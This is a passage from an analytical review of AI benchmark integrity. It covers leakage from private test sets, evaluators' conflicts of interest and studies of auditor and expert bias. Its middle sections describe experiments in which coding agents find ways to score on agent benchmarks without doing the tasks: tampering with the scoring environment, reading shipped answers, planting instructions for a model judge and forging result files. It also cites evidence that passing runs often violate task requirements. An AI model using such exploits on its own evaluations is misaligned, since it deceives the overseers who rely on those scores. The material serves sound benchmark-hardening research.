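The size of the improvement depends on the developer's beliefs about the draw. The loss to society is at most 4B times the total variation distance between those beliefs and μ, where B is the largest difference that any two models can show on one task. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. A well-informed developer who believes that the evaluator is equally well-informed will build nearly the best model. But if the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator knows only English, it has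 no reason to improve the model's Welsh.

### How leakage erodes the benefit

A score from a single task is mostly noise. Drawing k tasks cuts the variance by about a factor of k, but if the developer sees the tasks after each round, it also learns more about the private set. Truong and colleagues bound the loss to society after t rounds by

$$\text{loss} \le 4B\cdot\frac{kt}{kt+|F|}$$

where |F| is the number of tasks that matter. For k = 10 and |F| = 1,000:

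| Rounds | Tasks seen, counting repeats | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.04B |
| 10 | 100 | 0.36B |
| 33 | 330 | 0.99B |
| 34 | 340 | 1.01B |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2B |

The loss can never exceed B, because society's value is an average of task scores and no task score can differ by more than B. The formula reaches B when kt is a third of |F|, which here happens between rounds 33 and 34, and it gives no information after that. It is only an upper bound on the loss, so a rising bound doesn't prove that the loss rises.

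The theorem assumes that the developer knows every task in F and starts with beliefs that match μ exactly, so learning about the evaluator's real test can only make those beliefs worse. A developer who starts out knowing less than the evaluator about what matters might learn something useful from a leak.

Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation with 400 tasks derived from 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The evaluator was aware of four of the eight underlying skills. As the theory predicts, the loss grew over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks per round. But leakage did little harm in this setting, since the loss never exceeded roughly 0.006, while the value of the models in a related experiment ranged from about 0.25 to 0.55.

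### Adding newly discovered tasks

The paper's remedy is to keep revising the test. In each round, the evaluator finds an area the test neglects, perhaps through user complaints. Large gaps are more likely to be found than small ones. The evaluator then moves a share ρ of the test's weight to tasks in and around that area. With ρ = 0.1, about 35% of the original mismatch is left after ten rounds and 12% after twenty, plus a remainder that persists because each repair covers only one neighbourhood.

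Correction also makes the developer's knowledge go out of date. With ten tasks per round and ρ = 0.1, the developer never has more than about 100 tasks' worth of current information. The earlier formula then gives a bound of 0.36B, however many rounds the game lasts.

The paper gives a formula for the number of tasks per round that best balances noise against leakage. In two simulated settings, the formula gave about 10 and 12 tasks, while the best numbers in the simulations were 3 and 34. The formula is therefore a rough guide at most, although in the setting where 34 was best, many other choices did almost as well.

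The paper's update rule implies that correction distorts comparisons over time, although the paper doesn't analyse this effect. If ρ is 0.1 and a chatbot safely handles 80% of the original requests and 40% of those in the newly found areas, its expected score falls from 80% to 76% after one round and to 54% after ten, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. A developer whose chatbot kept scoring 80% would have improved it considerably.

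The evaluator can rerun old models on each new version if those models are still available. It can also keep some tasks in every version for comparison, but a developer has the most chances to learn those tasks. With only ten pass-or-fail tasks per round, a chatbot with a true score of 80% has a standard error of about 13 points, so most changes from one round to the next would be noise even if the benchmark stayed the same.

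### An evaluator with interests of its own

Truong and colleagues assume a benevolent evaluator, whose payoff is the same as society's, unlike the evaluator in Laufer and colleagues' three-player model. Without this assumption, the features that constrain the developer give the evaluator more freedom.

An evaluator who wants to please a client can draw ten private tasks at random, look at the score, and draw again. If the client's chatbot passes 80% of the tasks overall, the best score from three draws averages 90%. This is the same kind of selection as choosing among versions, but the scores vary much more by chance. Outsiders can't detect it unless the evaluator has committed to a draw in advance.

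Correction can go wrong in the same way. The mathematics works for any set of weights, so an evaluator who replaces μ with its own preferences will steer the test towards those instead. It could keep finding gaps where a competitor is weak, even though every added task might be worth testing. An evaluator who mainly wants a stable, widely cited benchmark is tempted instead to set ρ close to zero. In the simulations, losses were highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected slowly, and Truong and colleagues note that many benchmarks work this way by default.

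In a separate position paper, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues warn that an organisation that runs a private benchmark and also sells consulting may shape the test to favour paying clients. They propose keeping the questions private while publishing what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. That would help outsiders challenge a lopsided choice of topics, but they still wouldn't know how many times the evaluator has drawn questions from the private pool.

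## Experiments that attack and repair benchmarks in rounds

The theory of repeated revision assumes that somebody keeps finding gaps in a benchmark and closing them. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on ten real benchmarks for agents. They built BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for ways to score without doing the tasks. The benchmarks cover programming, web browsing, desktop software and similar work, so they measure capability rather than safety. But the experiment measures both of the evaluator's jobs, because one agent breaks the metric and another uses the results to repair it.

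### Eight mistaken assumptions

BenchJack guides a coding agent through three steps. The agent first maps how the benchmark produces a score and where the tested model's output enters that process. It then checks for eight classes of flaw compiled from past incidents. Finally, it writes an exploit, a program that collects as many points as possible without solving any tasks, and runs it through the benchmark's official scoring procedure. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a tested model, and the agent may not change the benchmark beforehand.

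Behind each class of flaw is a mistaken assumption about the score:

| Class of flaw | Mistaken assumption |
|---|---|
| No isolation | The agent can't alter the place where scoring happens |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can't look up the answers |
| Scoring program runs the agent's output as code | The output is only data |
| Unprotected model judge | The answer contains no instructions to the judge |
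| Weak text matching | An answer that contains the right word is right |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | A check that crashed or never ran doesn't matter |
| Reliance on the agent's own records | A result file that the agent could have written is genuine |
| Excessive permissions | The agent will use extra access only for the task |

The exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, the lowest being 79 of 88 tasks on SkillsBench, a test of coding skills. On AgentBench, which mixes several kinds of task, the exploit scored on 300 of 903 tasks. BenchJack also listed 219 flaws, but that total doesn't show how weak the benchmarks are, because most flaws affected either one task or every task. One flaw that affects every task can give an attacker a perfect score, while dozens of bugs in individual tasks barely change the attacker's score.

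These scores show what an attacker who has read the scoring code can do. Wang and colleagues did not show that models use such exploits in ordinary test runs, and they note that some might be hard for a model to devise. The 100% for WebArena, a test of web browsing, may also be too high. A language model judges some of its tasks, and the program that stood in for the tested model also answered in place of the judge, which a real model being tested could not do.

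*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, examined 4,487 ordinary runs that had passed one of five coding benchmarks. It found that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task, a figure that includes plain oversights as well as gaming. Removing those runs lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The audit covered only runs that had passed, so it could lower scores but not raise them.

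### What one round of repairs achieved

Wang and colleagues next gave each exploit and the list of flaws to a second coding agent, which patched the benchmark. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working. BenchJack then attacked the patched benchmarks from scratch.

| Benchmark | Hackable before repair | Hackable after one round of repair |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
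| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |

Only the last four patches cut the hackable share by more than half. A team that had only rerun its old exploits would have declared nearly everything fixed. The fresh attack is the experiment's best feature because it is adaptive in the sense that Carlini and colleagues recommend for testing defences.

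Patches held up best where the agent could not alter anything the scoring program reads. On Terminal-Bench, the agent fully controls the machine that later runs the tests, and patching the scoring code does not change that. Wang and colleagues call such patches "friction, not walls" and say benchmarks like this need to be redesigned.

Two of the figures should be read with caution. For FrontierSWE, the team could not obtain the original software images for the tasks and used minimal substitutes. On some of these, the scoring script aborted before the repair took effect, although the attack also worked where the repair did run. On SWE-bench Pro, the new exploits succeeded on 171 of the 266 tasks from Python projects and on none of the other 465. The new exploits were specific to Python projects, so they may have failed on some of the other 465 only because BenchJack wrote nothing for those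 tasks, though the repairs did block an earlier attack on projects written in Go.

### What "unhackable" means after three rounds

The team then ran three rounds of attack and repair on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The hackable share fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The paper's summary describes a fall from nearly 100%, but AgentBench started at 33%. WebArena and OSWorld were already below 10% after one round, so the later rounds removed only the last few percent on those two.

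Wang and colleagues chose these four because their patches had held up best in the one-round study. They conclude that repeated repair works on benchmarks "without fatal design flaws", but the choice of benchmarks partly guaranteed that result. The other six did not go through three rounds, so we don't know how far their scores would have fallen.

The paper calls WebArena and OSWorld "unhackable" after the repairs, but the team observed only that BenchJack found no further exploits. The repairs targeted exploits that BenchJack had found, so neither the repairs nor the final measurement covered flaws that BenchJack could not find. The attacker and the repairer also both ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an assumption that misled the repairer could easily have misled the attacker too. They did not share every mistaken assumption, since the attacker defeated most of the repairs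 in the one-round study, but nobody measured how many they shared.

The loop also included no honest attempts at the tasks. A benchmark that rejects every answer has a hackable share of zero, so that share alone can't distinguish it from a well-repaired one.

An independent second auditor would have different blind spots, and its results could be used to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose BenchJack finds 20 flaws in a benchmark, another auditor finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The other auditor found half of the flaws that BenchJack found, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which puts the total near 30. Together the two auditors found 25, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. If both auditors tend to overlook the same kinds of flaw, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low, so a second copy of BenchJack would be unsuitable.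 The 219 flaws come from a single auditor, so they can't be used to make this estimate.

Abdelnabi and colleagues warn of a similar circularity when one agent writes test tasks for another that shares its biases. They recommend varying the models, training data and tools.

### Later experiments with a separate attacker

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of attacker matters. In their loop, one agent attacks the scoring program, another repairs it, and a solver checks that honest solutions still pass. A task counts as robust when three attacks in a row fail. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak Google model. The team then tested the repaired scoring programs with stronger models that had played no part in the repairs.

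One of the benchmarks was KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics chips. In the simplest version of the attack-and-repair loop, the attacker couldn't read the scoring code and repairs weren't shared between tasks. This version classified the test task as robust in its second round.

| Version of the scoring program | Attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro that succeeded | Attacks by Claude Opus 4.7 that succeeded |
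|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 76% | 61% |
| Simplest loop, declared robust | 20% | 61% |
| Attacker reads the scoring code, tasks share repairs | 0% | 0% |

The repairs from the simplest loop worked fairly well against another Google model but not at all against Anthropic's. The test covered only one task, with 49 attacks per model, which is too little to tell how often repairs fail to carry over between model families. But it shows that a loop can label a task robust even when an outside attacker does exactly as well as before.

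The best version never received the "robust" label. Its attacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds, even though the stronger models' attacks had all failed since the eighth round. An attacker that keeps finding exploits can therefore be a better sign than one that soon stops, because it gives the repairer more to fix.

The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look, because Zhong and colleagues collected the strong models' attacks once and rescored the same programs against every version. Those models never got to attack the repairs. The loop's final version also rejected every honest solution from both models. The loop had checked its repairs against a single reference solution that didn't use a common way of submitting code, so the check passed repairs that blocked that method. In the eleventh round, the repairer found the problem by running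 its own test and fixed it, but repairs imported from other tasks later overwrote the fix. After the team loosened some repairs, honest solutions passed about as often as they had before the repairs, and the attacks still failed.

Results on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench were more modest. Attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 39% of the time before the repairs and 17% after. When the team gave the model exploits that people had discovered, it succeeded 50% of the time before the repairs and still 39% after. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%.

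Zhong and colleagues argue that shared blind spots matter less when the attacker in the loop and the tested model belong to the same generation, since both would think of similar exploits. This is reasonable for a benchmark that will only test that generation. The argument doesn't apply to later models, and the weak result on exploits discovered by people suggests that it applies little to those exploits either.

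In October 2026, a team with some of the same members ran new attacks on each repaired version. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used small OpenAI models for the repairs and stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the final attacks. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, as a share of attempts.

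| Version of the benchmark | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without the scoring code | Attacks that succeed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Scoring moved to a separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| The same, without checks on the repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

The third row could be read as a success or a failure. An attacker who can't see the scoring code now rarely succeeds, but one who can see it still succeeds in most attempts. The gap is even wider on KernelBench, where the success rates are 0% and 81.1%. Many benchmarks publish their scoring code, so the higher rate is plausible.

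The last row shows why attack success rate alone is a bad target. Without the checks, attacks succeed less often, so an evaluator who looked only at attacks would prefer this version, but it also rejects many honest solutions. The checks included a review of each patch, a rerun of known honest solutions and a new attempt by a solver who had not seen the earlier ones. With one patch, all 11 known solutions passed but a new one failed because the patch left out a file it needed.

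Repeated rounds seem to help. Opus 5's success rate with the scoring code fell from 96.1% to 76.8% after two rounds and to 63.1% after fifteen. When the team instead collected up to 15 attacks and made a single repair, using the same checks, the rate was 83.3%. But the single repair cost only about a sixth as much, so some of the difference may come from the extra spending rather than from working in rounds.

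This loop, too, can stop after three failed attacks if a few other conditions are met. An attacker with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will fail three times in a row 51% of the time, so three failures are weak evidence that no exploits remain. The final measurement is also not fully independent, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol was one of the three strong attackers and also judged whether each successful attack, including its own, was a real exploit.

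The number of hackable tasks reported varies between studies. Zhong and colleagues report that 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were hackable, while Zeng and colleagues report 47, though both groups give the same total of 3,632 successful attacks. Wang and colleagues, whose attacker could read the scoring code, report an exploit that worked on every Terminal-Bench task they ran.

### Questions written to defeat a model

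These loops keep the tasks and change the scoring, whereas an older line of research changed the questions. Around 2020, language models were reaching human scores on standard tests of reading and inference while still making obvious mistakes. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a platform on which people write questions that a current model gets wrong but another person gets right. Researchers can train a new model on those questions, then ask people to write questions that the new model gets wrong. The platform's first tasks included recognising hate speech and answering questions about a text.

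In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) objected that this method guarantees low scores for current models but not that the test measures the ability of interest. If a model handles negation well but puns badly, people who try to defeat it will write puns. The test then no longer covers negation, which a competent reader needs, and evaluators may not notice if a later model handles it badly.

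In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either against a model or without one, then trained models on each set. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse on a varied collection of tests from other sources. This fits the objection, since these models seem to have learned something narrower than reading. The evidence about benchmarks is indirect, though, because the experiment compared training data rather than test scores.

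Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) later got a more favourable result in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They collected 20 rounds of questions about a small set of passages. Models trained on the adversarial questions made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test than models trained on ordinary questions. So adversarial data collection can improve models over many rounds, at least when people can cover a narrow subject thoroughly.

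In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 different models to filter easy questions out of existing tests. The ranking of the tested models changed depending on which model did the filtering, and the filtering kept a disproportionate share of questions on which human labellers disagreed. In smaller experiments on questions that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model's performance fell most.

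Suppose two chatbots each give harmful answers to 10% of all requests, and their failures are unrelated. A team collects 100 requests that defeat the first chatbot. The first chatbot fails all 100 and the second fails about 10, although they are equally safe. Using several models to choose the requests, or testing only models that had no part in the choice, would make the comparison fairer.

### Applying this to safety benchmarks

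Bowman and Dahl's objection has less force when a test measures a chatbot's worst-case behavior. Dangerous instructions are still dangerous when they answer a very odd request, and the request belongs in the test if the threat model allows it. The objection applies fully when a team uses the same requests to rank chatbots or to estimate how often they cause harm. Disputed labels are also a serious problem for safety tests, because a search for requests that defeat a chatbot will find many where people disagree about what counts as harm.

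All eight of BenchJack's classes can affect a safety test for tool-using agents. For a chatbot that only returns text, the main ones are instructions aimed at the judge, weak text matching and gaps in the scoring logic. For example, if the scoring program counts a crashed or empty response as safe, a chatbot can improve its score by failing to answer.

Wang and colleagues' checklist for benchmark designers includes an easy test for such gaps, in which designers run an agent that returns nothing and treat any score above zero as a flaw. An agent that returns nothing gets a perfect score on the 100 harmful requests, as does one that refuses everything, so the test has to use the harmless requests, where an empty answer should fail.

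A repair loop for a safety benchmark would need similar controls. Its attacker would look for harmful answers that the judge marks safe, and its repairer would make the judge stricter. Without another check, the loop could end with a judge that flags everything. In place of the honest solver, the loop would use answers that people have labelled safe, including new ones the repairer hasn't seen, and it should reject any repair that makes the judge flag them.

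## Experiments on whether evaluators favour the side that pays them

The attackers and repairers in these loops were programs with no client to please. Human evaluators often have one, and the cleanest test of whether this matters is to change who they work for while keeping what they evaluate the same. The experiments that do this come from outside AI, and their subjects are pollution auditors, expert witnesses, and advisers who can gain by misleading the person they advise.

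### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting kinds of factory in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

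Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years at a random 233 of 473 plants. They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat readings are called back-checks.
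- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

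| | Plant hires the auditor | Auditor assigned and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often audits than back-checks showed compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the back-checks put the figure at 59%. The new system removed most of the false reports of compliance, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

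The back-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so some of the errors made plants look dirtier than they were. This was probably because writing down a narrow pass cost less than taking a sample. So some of the false readings would have occurred even if the auditor had no wish to help the client.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The difference therefore can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new scheme. (When Duflo and colleagues compared each reading with its back-check, the difference within firms pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant.)

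Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system about six months after the last audits. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, which were also the plants most likely to have their power cut off. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extreme readings at plants under the old system account for part of the average effect, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap those readings.

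### Why the experiment can't show which change mattered

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and the accuracy bonus applied to all of them from the second year. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If auditors face back-checks but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. If auditors are assigned at random but the fee doesn't cover the sampling, they have a reason to invent the readings. If the fee is higher but there are no checks, auditors can keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant.

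The evidence about the bonus is weaker. When the bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers had also reassigned auditors at the start of that year. The number of audit firms in the new system rose from 18 to 27, so some of the jump could have come from a change in who did the audits.

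For AI evaluation, the experiment is good evidence that an evaluator's reports can depend heavily on who chooses, pays and checks the evaluator. Gujarat's old system resembles the one Kalkar and colleagues describe, in which AI companies invite or hire the people who test them. But the experiment doesn't show that paying AI evaluators from a central fund would be enough, because it didn't test central payment without back-checks.

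Back-checks are also harder to copy in safety benchmarks. A second college can measure the same chimney and get close to the true value. A second team can similarly check a benchmark judge's decisions by relabelling a sample of answers, but it can't reliably check for attacks that the first team missed, because it may miss them too.

### Experts who scored the same files for opposite sides

Pollution is a physical quantity that someone else can measure. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes more judgement, as does assessing how dangerous an offender is. In American courts, the prosecution or the defence often hires the forensic psychologists and psychiatrists who assess offenders.

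In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic experts to score the same offenders' files and deceived them about who the client was. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training in two standard risk assessments, and in return the experts agreed to come back a few weeks later and score files for $100 each. A real lawyer then met them for 15 minutes and claimed to work for the prosecution with half of them and for the defence with the other half. Only four guessed that the case was invented.

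One assessment was the PCL-R, a checklist on which an expert rates psychopathic traits, and the other was the Static-99, which estimates the risk of reoffending from a more standardised set of factors. On the PCL-R, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than experts who thought they were working for the defence did. A score of 30 or more usually counts as high, so a three-point difference can matter in a borderline case.

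The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. The prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairings, although ordinary disagreement would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The Static-99 scores differed in the same direction but by less, with gaps of more than two standard errors in 18 to 20% of pairings.

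The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the client made no difference. This is an average, and Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that not every expert showed the effect.

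The experts were poor at recognising the bias in themselves. After the study, the researchers sent them their scores for comparison and asked who was most vulnerable to the bias. People in the public sector named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named the experienced. The size of the effect did not depend on experience or specialty. An evaluator's sincere belief in their own objectivity is therefore weak evidence that they are objective.

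Both groups in the experiment earned the same fee, and the lawyer gave each a short talk tailored to its side, so a feeling of belonging to a team could have produced the effect without any financial motive. The experiment also had no group working for a neutral client, so the difference in scores doesn't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

### Stricter scoring rules and structured methods

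The smaller gap on the Static-99 suggests that precise scoring rules leave less room for a client's influence. With only two instruments, something else about them could explain the difference, though it is in the expected direction. The result is a reason for a safety benchmark to use a judge with narrow criteria, such as whether an answer names a specific ingredient, rather than one who rates answers as "harmful" on general impression. However, narrow criteria can miss harmful answers that take an unexpected form, so the benchmark may lose some construct validity.

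A strict scoring rule also doesn't control how evaluators report and interpret the scores. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, cite research in which experts reported and interpreted scores from a revised Static-99 differently depending on which side usually hired them. That research can't show that the client caused the difference because, as *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out, field studies of this kind aren't true experiments. Lawyers may hire experts who already lean their way. AI companies could choose evaluators the same way, and fixed pay wouldn't prevent it.

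Otzipka and Volbert's experiment gave a less alarming result than the one by Murrie and colleagues. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's testimony in a sexual abuse case for the defence, the prosecution side or the court. Participants' ratings of the testimony's credibility did not differ significantly by client, but those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the child's account. The equivalent in a safety report would be an accurate score accompanied by examples chosen to favour the client.

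Half the participants also used a structured method in which they compared each piece of evidence with several competing explanations, but this didn't significantly reduce the bias. Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier sets of experiments on testimony that also tried to make people consider alternatives. In one, the researchers created loyalty to a client but couldn't reduce it. In the other, letters from opposing parties didn't create any loyalty in the first place.

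These weaker results don't refute the earlier one. Otzipka and Volbert's participants worked online for vouchers of five or seven euros, and over half were students, whereas Murrie's experts met a lawyer in person and believed the case was real. Otzipka and Volbert had also planned for at least 206 participants but settled for fewer, so they could easily have missed a small difference in the ratings. Together, the studies suggest that working for one side can bias expert judgement but doesn't always, and that telling people to consider the alternatives doesn't reliably prevent the bias.

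### When disclosure backfires

A much easier response is to let evaluators keep their clients but require evaluators to disclose them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, note that nearly all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes it for private AI leaderboards, whose operators may sell training data to the developers they rank. Each evaluator would publish a "Financial Incentive Statement".

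Disclosing a conflict of interest is meant to make readers more sceptical. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the conflict, and that disclosure can make the advice more biased. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers examined two reasons advice can become more biased. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and they may feel morally entitled to exaggerate because the other person has been warned.

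Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave readers worse off, as in this hypothetical case. Suppose a chatbot handles 70 of 100 harmful requests safely, and an evaluator who works for its developer reports 75. Readers who don't know about the connection believe the figure and are wrong by 5. Now suppose the evaluator discloses the connection and, expecting scepticism, reports 80. If readers subtract 3 to allow for the conflict, they conclude that the score is 77 and are wrong by 7. They would have to subtract 10 to get the right answer, but they can't work that out from the disclosure.

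Later work disagrees about how often this happens outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that in some experiments, features of real life such as feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. The objection is reasonable, since most biased evaluators probably believe what they report. But Cain helped run the original experiments, so he isn't a neutral judge of the studies that qualify them.

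In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers with reputations to protect. The advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins and gained if the client overvalued a particular jar. Deck and Tracy conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion depends on clients choosing their advisers, because a client who wants the truth will drop a misleading one. In Gujarat, the plants chose their auditors, and competition produced cheap audits with readings that suited the plants. AI evaluators who compete for work from developers are more like those auditors than like the advisers in the experiment.

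Disclosing who paid for a benchmark can still be useful. The experiments tested how far people trust one adviser's word, whereas a published benchmark also has specialist readers, who can use the disclosure to decide which results to re-test. But the evidence suggests that disclosure alone is not a sufficient remedy, particularly when the attacks or the judge's instructions are private and outsiders cannot check the score.

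### No comparable experiment with red-teamers

A brief search found no experiment that assigned AI evaluators or red-teamers to different payers, though one may exist. The closest study is *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), in which Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that incentives ranged from fixed fees and prize money to appeals to help make AI safe. They then ran 22,500 automated attacks, giving the same attacking model different instructions, but they didn't vary the incentives or use human red-teamers.

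Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with an explicit definition of harm and 18.7% without one. These figures come from five existing sets of instructions that also differed in other ways, so the examples and definitions may not have caused the differences. Still, evaluators with a stake in the outcome could run the full number of attacks and change the score by how they word the task.

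Recommendations on incentives go further than the evidence supports. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) advises developers to reward red-teamers for getting past every safeguard, so that they try to make the estimated risk as high as possible. This is a sensible way to counter a lack of effort, but the forensic experiment suggests that people on one side may also judge borderline cases in its favour, so someone other than the red-teamers should decide which attacks succeeded.

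An experiment on whether the payer affects evaluators' labels would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give people the same 300 chatbot answers to label and tell them, at random, that the client was the developer, a critic of the developer, or neither. Comparing the first two groups with the neutral group would show which side's labels had shifted. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an effect as large as the largest in the forensic study would take roughly 25 people per group, and detecting one half that size would take about 90.

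Such an experiment would still test only loyalty to a payer. The auditors in Gujarat hadn't set the pollution limits, and the forensic experts hadn't written the PCL-R, so neither study shows how people behave when they have to look for flaws in their own benchmark. Their attachment to it might be weaker than loyalty to a client, or it might be stronger because it doesn't end with the contract.

To measure whether people are reluctant to criticise a benchmark they built, researchers could randomly assign them to build one or to receive one built by someone else, then pay everyone the same amount for each flaw they found in it. Builders know their benchmark better, which could hide any reluctance, so a third group would need to study the benchmark for as long as the builders had worked on it, without making any of the design decisions. If the builders found fewer flaws than this third group,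 attachment to their own work would be a likely reason, although they might also be overlooking flaws that came from their own assumptions. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing both groups the same suspected flaws and asking which were serious enough to report.

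## What happened when outside teams re-tested published defences

Re-tests of published defences come close to the experiment just described, because authors and outsiders attack the same system. The differences are that they test defences rather than benchmarks, and that the attackers were not randomly assigned. They still measure the gap between the robustness authors report for their own defences and what outsiders later find.

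The oldest re-tests concern image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker slightly changes a picture's pixels to make the classifier mislabel it. The threat model limits the size of the change, and the usual score is the share of images the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They covered the accepted papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, except two that offered mathematical proofs. They broke six of the nine defences completely and one partly, using each paper's own threat model. They could not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two, which both train the classifier on attacked images.

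Standard attacks use a gradient, a calculation of how each pixel affects the classifier's error, to decide which pixels to change. The seven defences that failed all disrupted this calculation, for instance by adding randomness or rounding the pixel values. This stopped the standard attacks, but images that would fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues found such images by approximating the gradient or averaging it over many random runs.

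These were adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues add that an adaptive attack has to come after the defence is completely specified, so authors who change their defence need a new attack.

Some of the original teams had tried or considered attacks designed for their own defences. One team's defence converted pixel values into a coarser code. The team designed an attack on it and reported 80% accuracy under that attack, but the re-test found 30%. The team's paper already contained a warning sign. Images made to fool a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, and an attack with full access to the defended model should have cut it at least as far. Another team, whose defence resized images at random, considered a stronger attack that would cover more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind, and accuracy fell from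 32.8% to zero.

### Thirteen defences, most of them already attacked by their authors

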